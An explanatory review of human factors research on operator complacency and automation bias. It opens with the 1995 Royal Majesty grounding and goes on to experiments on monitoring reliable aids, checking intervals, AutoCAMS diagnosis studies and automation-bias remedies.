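# Delegating Tasks to Automation: Complacency, Automation Bias and Performance When Conditions Are Not Ideal

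## Delegating to automation, and what can go wrong

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do themselves. It seldom removes people altogether. A pilot watching an autopilot and a doctor reading a scan with software that marks suspicious areas are both *operators*, people who use, supervise or delegate to an automated aid, and both are still responsible for the result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have described two recurring problems. Operators tend to check a reliable aid too little (*complacency*) and to go along with it when it is wrong (*automation bias*). These habits do little visible harm until the aid fails or is used in a situation it wasn't built for, as happened on a cruise ship in 1995.

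### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the trouble began with a loose cable. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the source for the events that follow.

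The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated. After one short recovery, the receiver lost the satellites for good and switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, compass heading and speed. Those estimates did not account for wind and sea, so the bridge display showed the ship on its track while an east-north-easterly wind pushed it steadily off to the west-south-west.

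The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and then showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the console where the watch officer normally sat. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected. The receiver marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a frozen position.

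As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This safeguard failed because the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed inputs. The two calculated positions agreed almost exactly as both drifted away from the true position.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal an error in the GPS position. A second receiver used Loran-C, a radio system with stations on land, and it gave the right position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at five and six o'clock that last afternoon and found their positions about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile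 with how far off course the ship must have been by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

Shortly before seven the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles away. The second officer took over at eight. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red ones, which belonged to radio towers on Nantucket and would not normally be visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never found the next buoy either, but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead. At 10:25 the ship struck. (The NTSB puts the time for which the crew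 missed the error at more than 34 hours; its own timeline gives about 33 and a half.)

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first among the probable causes. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction.

### Supervision, complacency and bias

The officers' work on that voyage was *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and steps in, instead of acting directly. They had programmed a track and chosen a position source, and their remaining job was to confirm that the equipment was working and the ship was where it should be. The autopilot's manufacturer warned in its manual that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in overseeing it. As a remedy, it proposed a further stage of automation, in which a machine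 would also do the supervising.

Every aid has a *design case*, the range of situations for which its makers built and tested it. Outside that range, the operator has to do the work. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) says that rule-bound equipment is built on the assumption that an operator will handle whatever the rules do not cover. This works only if the operator knows what the rules leave out. The officers of the Royal Majesty probably did not know that their position alarm was useless when the receiver was on dead reckoning.

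The crew had some reason to trust the GPS. For three years it had been accurate apart from short spells of bad reception, and those usually set off the loud alarm and made the radar map jump about. This time there was no alarm and the map stayed still. Researchers use *first failure* for the first error an operator meets after a long run of correct automation. The loss of the antenna seems to have been the first time the GPS went wrong without obvious signs, though it was not strictly a first failure because the crew had seen the GPS go wrong before.

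Complacency means checking an automated aid less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. The definition includes that standard because it is sensible to check a good instrument less often than a bad one. The officers of the Royal Majesty checked regularly, plotting the ship's position every hour, but they stopped following the seaman's rule of using at least two independent sources of position. The NTSB found their monitoring deficient by that rule.

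Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The chief officer felt no need to confirm the buoy by eye because the display already showed its position. Complacency and automation bias often occur together, but a person can also discount evidence they already have, as the second officer did when his lookouts reported the red lights to him.

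This can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. No alarm sounded for the lost satellites, for example, so nobody dealt with them for a day and a half. A *commission error* is acting on an aid's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence, as when the second officer relied on the GPS to report a buoy he had not seen. The two can be hard to separate in real accidents. When he held his course past the red lights, he was following a wrong display and also failing to act because no alarm had sounded. An experimenter can separate them by deciding beforehand whether the aid will give no warning or a false instruction.

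### What a machine can take over, and with how much authority

The crew had given the autopilot almost the whole job of keeping to the track, but operators can also hand over much less. The usual terms for describing how much they hand over come from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. According to PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the stages come from a four-stage model of human information processing, so each corresponds to something a person would do.

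| Stage | The machine's part on the Royal Majesty | The same work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The GPS receiver supplies a position | Sighting buoys, taking soundings, reading the Loran-C |
| Analysing it | The autopilot compares the position with the track | Plotting fixes on a chart and judging the drift |
| Choosing | The autopilot works out a correction to the heading | Deciding on a new heading |
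| Acting | The autopilot moves the rudder | Steering by hand |

Within a stage, the machine can have more or less authority. Parasuraman and colleagues used a scale of ten levels. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a shorter scale with five modes. In the first, the person decides and acts alone. In the second, the system suggests and the person decides. In the third, the system decides and acts if the person agrees. In the fourth, it acts unless the person vetoes it. In the fifth, it acts with no human involvement. For example, a ship's computer could recommend a turn, ask the officer's permission to make it, or make it unless the officer objected.

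The *degree of automation* combines how many of the stages a machine covers with how much authority it has in each. Experimenters have tried to measure whether operators cope worse with a failure when the degree of automation is higher. There was reason to expect somewhat worse performance because automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people who work with it, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill.

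Researchers dispute how well the scheme predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems, and that more than human information processing shapes the outcome. The Royal Majesty case supports their view to some extent, because the table shows which work the machine was doing but leaves out the unconnected alarm and the receiver in another room. The scheme's terms are still convenient, and most useful, for describing what a person has delegated.

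### Who sets the level

With *static* automation, the level of automation is fixed. A passenger lift, for example, runs its doors and motor the same way on every trip. With *adaptive* automation, the machine changes the level. A cockpit system might take over fuel monitoring when it detects that the pilot has fallen behind, and hand the task back later. With *adaptable* automation, the operator changes the level.

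The Royal Majesty's autopilot was adaptable in this sense. In navigation mode it followed the programmed track, and in course mode it steered a heading the officer had selected. The officers switched to course mode when bad reception made the radar map jump. They had learned by trial and error to do this before acknowledging the alarm, because otherwise the autopilot accepted the erroneous positions. This skilled workaround depended on their noticing that something was wrong, and on the last voyage the map did not jump.

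Hornbæk's *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* summarises a study by Roy and colleagues in which people operating a simulated crane could keep using the automation or continue by hand. Their choice depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy the job was to do by hand. An operator who misjudges the automation's accuracy may therefore choose the wrong level of automation.

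*Flexible delegation* is a richer form of adaptable automation in which the operator assigns tasks at any level of detail, adds constraints and can revise them. In some systems, such as the Playbook interface of Christopher Miller and colleagues, the operator can delegate by calling a *play*, a named plan prepared in advance.

### When conditions are not ideal

*Non-optimal conditions* are any departure from the design case, on the machine's side or the operator's. Four kinds matter most for what follows.

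- **The aid gives no warning when it should.** The position alarm on the Royal Majesty is the plain example. An operator who waits for an alarm has no prompt to look, and omission errors are the likely result.
- **The aid gives wrong advice.** The ship's map display showed a precise and believable position that was miles out. The danger here is the commission error, and a convincing display makes it worse.
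- **The aid works as built but does not fit the task.** The crew had left the alarm on the depth sounder at 0 metres, a sensible setting in harbour, where it would otherwise sound all the time. At sea they normally set it to 3 metres. The NTSB judged that the usual setting might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Nothing in the instrument was broken.
- **The operator is overloaded, tired or out of practice.** The aid may be in perfect order while the person has no attention or skill to spare for supervising it.

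One accident can involve several of these at once. The receiver and the autopilot each behaved as their makers intended, but they were badly matched, which produced both the missing alarm and the false position. Overload and tiredness had little to do with the accident. The weather was good, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue, noting that the second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous watch and napped before his last one.

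Lack of practice differs from the other items in the list because automation can itself cause it. This is part of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control. Bainbridge used "irony" for a solution that increases the problem it was supposed to reduce, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) put it in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which are rare and hard. Meanwhile, the machine does the routine work that used to maintain operators' manual skill and feel for the process. When it fails, someone who has mostly been watching must diagnose a difficult fault and take over, perhaps quickly. More advanced systems therefore leave operators less everyday work to prepare them, even though their contribution may matter more.

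The argument fits the Royal Majesty only in part. The second officer had learned the bridge system in three weeks on the job, mostly in routine conditions, and the NTSB thought he probably had very little experience of malfunctions. But none of the four officers had worked with an integrated bridge before this ship, and the master had been at sea for 32 years. They presumably still knew how to identify a buoy or read a Loran-C receiver. They saw no reason to use those skills while the display showed the ship on its track, and that explains more here than lost skill does.

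## Why people check a reliable aid less

The officers of the Royal Majesty relied on a position receiver that had worked well for three years. Nobody can know whether they would have checked a less reliable receiver more carefully, but an experimenter can vary an aid's reliability and count the failures that people miss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

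### The 1993 experiment

Forty people took part across two experiments, which used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants had three tasks over four 30-minute sessions. They manually kept a marker on a target, which stood in for steering, and managed the fuel. The third task was to watch the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated monitor handled most of this task, but participants had to notice and respond to any malfunction it missed.

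The experimenters varied the monitor's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some participants, reliability stayed either high or low throughout, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than those with varying reliability, with usually quoted averages of about 33% and 82%.

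People may settle into a routine with any aid that performs consistently, and changes in its performance may break that routine. Neglect of good automation can't fully explain this result, because some of the constant monitors were consistently poor. Other experimenters have found that the level of reliability also matters. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

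Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also tested the engine gauges as the only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automated monitor was. So the gauges were not too hard to read, and having an automated monitor did not by itself stop people looking at them. Detection suffered when participants also had other tasks to do.

### Rare failures and experienced operators

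Even at its high reliability setting, the monitor in this experiment missed about one malfunction in eight, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft. Participants had many chances to learn that it was fallible, whereas a pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail. A single, unusual failure might therefore stand out more.

Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Participants watched for one failure in a 30-minute session. Some had a simple monitoring task, some had a complex one, and some had the complex one alongside other work. With the complex task and other work, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. With the complex task alone, timing made no difference. This fits the 1993 result, but people with the simple task also did worse late in the session, and they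 had nothing else to attend to, so competing work can't fully explain the decline. Attention to a dull display also fades by itself, as researchers knew long before cockpit automation.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested conditions closer to those of real equipment. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Reliability levels like those of real systems severely impaired their monitoring. Participants did worse when the displays took more thought to monitor, and their performance declined as they gained experience with the system. The experimenters also tested whether participants would detect a single failure over three sessions. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring got worse.

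People check automation less as they gain experience with it, so operators may not learn to supervise it just by using it. If nothing goes wrong while they use it, they learn only to expect no problems.

Professional skill doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Another review, *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), describes related experiments by Riley, in which participants could let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers while they kept a marker on target. Among students, the proportion using the automation did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it for as long as the failure lasted. Continuing to use a faulty aid isn't the same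 as failing to check it, and sorting characters is very different from flying, but the pilots' training evidently didn't make all of them quick to abandon the aid.

### Competition for attention

These results suggest an explanation based on where people direct their attention. Someone who neglects a manual task sees the effect almost at once, as when the marker drifts off its target. An automated task usually runs well unattended. Glancing at the gauges takes time away from steering and almost never reveals anything new, so people learn to do it less often. When they have no manual tasks, looking at the gauges takes little time away from anything else, and they keep doing it.

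Eye-tracking studies support this account. As Merritt and colleagues summarise them, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where it was presumably easier to see, but complacency persisted. It seems to depend more on what people choose to attend to than on where the task appears on the screen.

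Incident reports are consistent with this. Gawron describes a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US scheme to which pilots and others report their own mishaps. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task. One of Gawron's examples is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft had begun to descend. Reports written after the event are weaker evidence than eye movements, because people may not know why they failed to look at something. However, Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate cause, so distraction was not just another name for over-reliance.

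If operators' attention drifts because an automated task gives them nothing to do, temporarily returning the task to them should improve their monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that it did in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

### When checking less is sensible

Under the attention account, "complacency" may be the wrong word, since people may be right to check the gauges less often if they seldom find a problem. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator with the best possible checking strategy will miss some failures or find them late. Before calling someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked.

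A small calculation shows what is at stake. The numbers in it are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that an operator checks an aid every *T* hours and that each check costs *c*, in lost time or neglected work. The aid fails *f* times an hour on average, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *L*. Checking then costs *c/T* an hour. A failure can happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, *T*/2, which adds *fLT*/2 an hour:

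cost per hour = *c/T* + *fLT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*fL*))

Suppose each hour of an unnoticed failure is 100 times as bad as the effort of one check. If the aid fails once every 50 hours on average, the operator should check it every hour. If the aid is 100 times more reliable and fails once every 5,000 hours, the operator should check it every 10 hours, which is a tenth as often.

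| Failures per hour | Total cost per hour, checking every hour | Total cost per hour, checking every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 10.10 |
| 0.0002 | 1.01 | 0.20 |

Checking the poor aid only every 10 hours costs five times as much as checking it at the best interval, and that would be complacency. Checking the good aid every hour also costs about five times as much as it should. An operator who checks the good aid at the best interval will take five hours on average to notice a failure, and an investigator who knew only about that delay might well call the operator complacent.

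How often an operator should check an aid depends as much on the stakes as on the aid's reliability. If an unnoticed failure cost 10,000 an hour instead of 100, the operator should go back to checking the good aid every hour.

This doesn't excuse everyone who misses a failure. The formula assumes that losses build up steadily, but a ship heading for a shoal loses nothing for hours and then a great deal at once. Its officers have to check before it can reach the shoal, however reliable the receiver is. The formula also assumes that the operator knows the failure rate, and when that rate is very small, a clean record gives only a rough estimate of it. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.003 an hour, because an aid with that rate would run for 1,000 hours without failing about one time in twenty. At that rate, the best interval in the example is about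 two and a half hours rather than ten. People who judge an aid by its record alone can easily check it too little without being careless.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from earlier participants. In their model, unlike in the illustration above, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so the answer depends heavily on how one sets the penalties. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Bagheri and Jamieson took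 this as evidence against complacency as the reason for the poor monitoring.

Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience, which seems to contradict this. But the two findings are hard to compare because one concerns how efficiently people looked and the other whether they caught failures. Someone can look more efficiently and still miss an important failure.

### Measuring the checks directly

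A more direct way to answer the objection is to work out which checks a situation calls for and then record which ones people make. Researchers who did this needed a task in which every check could be recorded, so they used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits. They normally run by themselves, but a valve may leak or block, or a sensor may break.

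When one of these faults occurs, an automated aid raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and proposes a series of actions, which the operator carries out, including ordering a repair. If the diagnosis was right, the repair takes 60 seconds. The operator can also check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log records which readings the operator looked at. Two small extra tasks, noting down a value every minute and clicking on a symbol when it appears, keep the operator busy.

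For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it. An operator's score was the share of those readings the operator opened before ordering the repair. A score of one meant a full check and zero meant none. This measure doesn't depend on whether the aid fails, so an operator can score badly while the aid is working perfectly.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used AutoCAMS to test whether people check an aid more if they have seen it fail in training. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. All the students learned to find and manage faults by hand, and were warned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then failed to report two of the ten training faults for half of the students, and reported all ten correctly for the rest.

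In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The latter group had also been looking at more readings during quiet periods, at about 19 clicks a minute against 14. The percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference is large.

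The aid missed another fault three faults later, and this time 22% and 18% of the two groups failed to notice it. Experiencing one real failure during the test apparently helped the students who had only received a warning about as much as the training had helped the others. Training with failures therefore mattered most for the first failure, which is also the one that operators of highly reliable equipment are least prepared for.

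However, training with missed alarms did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed. When the aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, 74% of all the students followed it, with hardly any difference between the groups. In an earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, false diagnoses in training led people to verify diagnoses more thoroughly but not to check the system more when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn which function of an aid is unreliable and go on trusting the others. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every main function.

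How much students checked also affected whether they caught the aid's error. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the false diagnosis opened 89% of the necessary readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. But a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong, so some errors came from how people used the evidence and not from a failure to look at it.

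This answers much of Moray and Inagaki's argument, but not all of it. The list of necessary readings shows what a full check involves, but not that a full check was worth the trouble every time with an aid that had been right nine times in a row. The students had instructions to cross-check, so it is fair to say that they checked less than they should have. For an operator without such instructions, someone would still have to weigh the effort of checking against the risk. For the alarms, the researchers had no list of necessary checks and could only compare how often people looked. Students who noticed the first missed alarm did not differ reliably, on either measure of complacency, from students who didn't, so it is not clear that the extra clicking was what helped the trained group.

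### Is complacency an explanation?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency labels what happened without explaining it. An investigator finds that a crew missed a failure, calls the crew complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it. The official definition used by the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Gawron quotes, is open to this criticism. It describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to "non-vigilance", but the lapse itself is usually the only evidence that a crew was self-satisfied.

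Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending several psychological concepts that had drawn similar criticism, including situation awareness, workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, that researchers can measure them separately from the performance they are meant to explain, and that they yield predictions that could prove wrong.

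That defence works better for some studies of complacency than for others. It is weak for the 1993 experiment taken alone, because the missed failures there were both the sign of complacency and its supposed effect. Merritt and colleagues see the same circularity in any approach that infers complacency only from errors. The defence is stronger for eye tracking and for the AutoCAMS scores, because researchers observed the checking itself and could test whether people who checked less went on to make more errors. They did with the false diagnosis but not with the first missed alarm, which shows that the prediction could fail and so that complacency, measured this way, is more than a label for the errors.

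Dekker and Hollnagel's warning still applies to accidents, because investigators seldom have a record of where anyone looked. The Royal Majesty case was easier to judge than most, because the crew would have been breaking the two-source rule even if the ship had not run aground. Even there, calling the officers complacent describes their behaviour but doesn't explain why they trusted the receiver.

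### Can a questionnaire pick out complacent people?

If complacency were a lasting trait, employers might be able to test for it. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used the answers of 139 students to develop a questionnaire for this, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. People rate how strongly they agree, for example, that automatic teller machines save time compared with a human teller. Most of the items are about confidence in machines rather than about checking them.

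Gawron describes a test of the complacency scale in which Prinzel and colleagues had 40 students monitor an automated system while managing fuel and tracking by hand. Students with above-median complacency scores did worse at monitoring, as expected, but they also did worse at tracking, which was not automated. Gawron reports that the complacency scores had a correlation of 0.71 with answers to a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore have picked out people who are inattentive in general.

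Merritt and colleagues gave 475 people online the old scale and ten new statements. Answers to the old scale formed neither the four factors its developers had found nor a single factor. The new statements split into two sets, one about using automation to lighten one's workload and the other about whether automation is worth monitoring while it runs. Answers to the two sets were only weakly related, so a person who is keen to delegate isn't necessarily unwilling to check.

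The researchers then asked people how often they would monitor automation in imaginary situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. The monitoring statements predicted the answers, with a correlation of −0.38, but the old scale and the workload statements did not predict them to any useful degree. People who thought that watching automation was a waste of time said they would do less of it, which is not very surprising. These answers show only what people say they would do, and Merritt and colleagues called for tests against real behaviour.

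In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), participants who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse at monitoring a simulated cockpit display. But trust also rose with the system's reliability, so some of their answers may have reflected the system they had just used rather than a lasting trait.

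## Why people follow wrong advice and miss what an aid misses

Too little checking explains many of the errors people make with an automated aid, but not all of them. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner and colleagues, some students followed a false diagnosis even though they had opened every reading that could have proved it wrong. Researchers have looked for other causes by planting errors in aids and watching what people do with the contrary evidence in front of them.

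### Students with and without an aid

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka led much of the early research on automation bias. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students that tested whether people who make omission errors would have missed the same events without an aid.

Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on their own aircraft's symbol, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

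There were 100 events. The monitor failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, out of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | (none given) |
| All events handled correctly, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

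Students without the monitor noticed 97% of the six unannounced events, so these were not hard to spot. Students with the monitor missed about 41% of them. They also followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six. Still, they did better overall than students without the monitor, because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events.

On average, the students guessed that the monitor announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect was not why they followed it. Students who said the monitor let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors, with a correlation of about 0.4 for omission errors and about 0.6 for commission errors. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

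The previous section explained complacency as manual tasks drawing attention away from automated ones, which only partly fits this experiment. If the students had shifted the attention they saved to steering, they should have steered better than the others, but there was no reliable difference. They didn't find the work any easier either.

### A second person, a reminder and a warning

Most cockpits have two pilots, and a second person might catch what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 other students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had to watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

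The researchers tested two other remedies at the same time. Half of the students and pairs saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the monitor. Students also received one of three kinds of training: some learned that they could check the monitor's instructions, others that they must, and the rest learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor the reminder made a reliable difference. Training about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 for students taught only that they could check and 3.31 for those taught that they must. It had no effect on the number of events missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article, apparently based on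 the same experiment.

People working alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each had an independent 31% chance of missing an event, both would miss it only about 10% of the time. Pairs did much worse than that, so their lapses must have been linked. Both members may have relied on the same monitor, or each may have relied on the other. The multiplication problems may also have left the co-pilots too busy to help, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots flew in crews of two and also showed automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

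The warning helped with only one kind of error, probably because a wrong instruction appears at a definite moment, which gives a student who knows about commission errors a cue to look at the gauge, while nothing on the screen prompts a check when the monitor misses an event. This matters for regulation because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to enable the people overseeing high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias. The article will apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

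### Pilots, accountability and false memories

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable for their own performance had no significant effect on how well they did in simulated flights. Accountability might be expected to help if people make more errors when they feel that the machine is responsible. The pilots in the study flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials, and the simulated flights allowed both omission and commission errors.

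Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. An earlier conference paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describes the same association in students and commercial pilots.

This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, and someone who has just checked everything may well report having felt accountable. The evidence from imposed accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), another experiment from the same research group, students showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So accountability can help, at least with students, but an employer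 can't assume that telling professionals they must answer for the result will make them check more.

Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An investigator who asks a crew what they checked may therefore get a sincere answer that is wrong. The Royal Majesty's chief officer may have had a false memory of this kind when he testified that he had compared the two position receivers, though he also had an obvious interest in saying so.

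### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS, which logs the readings participants open, to examine what people do with evidence that contradicts the aid.

Their first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault and then gave a different amount of help depending on the group. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours. In that time, students using it got almost every diagnosis right, compared with about 91% for those working by hand.

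The aid misdiagnosed the next fault. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working by hand diagnosed the fault correctly. The amount of help the aid gave after its diagnosis did not significantly affect how many students followed it.

These students kept up their checks, opening about 94% of the readings they needed throughout the session. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort. Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings first.

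Students who caught the aid's error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who followed the false diagnosis spent no longer than usual, although the readings now contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues suggested that these students had kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. The times alone can't prove this, because someone who notices a contradiction will stop to think about it. Noticing the error may therefore have caused the longer looks, rather than the other way round.

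### What the students could remember

The second experiment tested the explanation more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. The 88 engineering students were divided into four groups. Half of the students received the false diagnosis after five correct ones and half after 20. Within each half, some had also seen the aid give a false diagnosis at the beginning.

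| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

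By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings they had checked. The numbers are small, but ordinary forgetfulness can't easily explain the gap between four out of five and four out of 77.

The three students who mistakenly reported a standard flow may instead have read the low value correctly, then remembered it differently because they had accepted the diagnosis. Their reports resemble the pilots' memories of cues that weren't there. The timing data from the first experiment make this explanation less likely, because people who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused. Either way, a record that someone opened the right screen doesn't show that they used the information on it.

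Manzey and colleagues concluded that a person can make a commission error by checking incompletely, by knowingly discounting contrary evidence, or by looking at the evidence without taking it in. These causes need different remedies. Asking operators to open more screens could help with incomplete checks, but it would not have helped the four students who had already opened everything. Having to write down each reading before seeing the diagnosis might have helped them, although the experiment did not test this.

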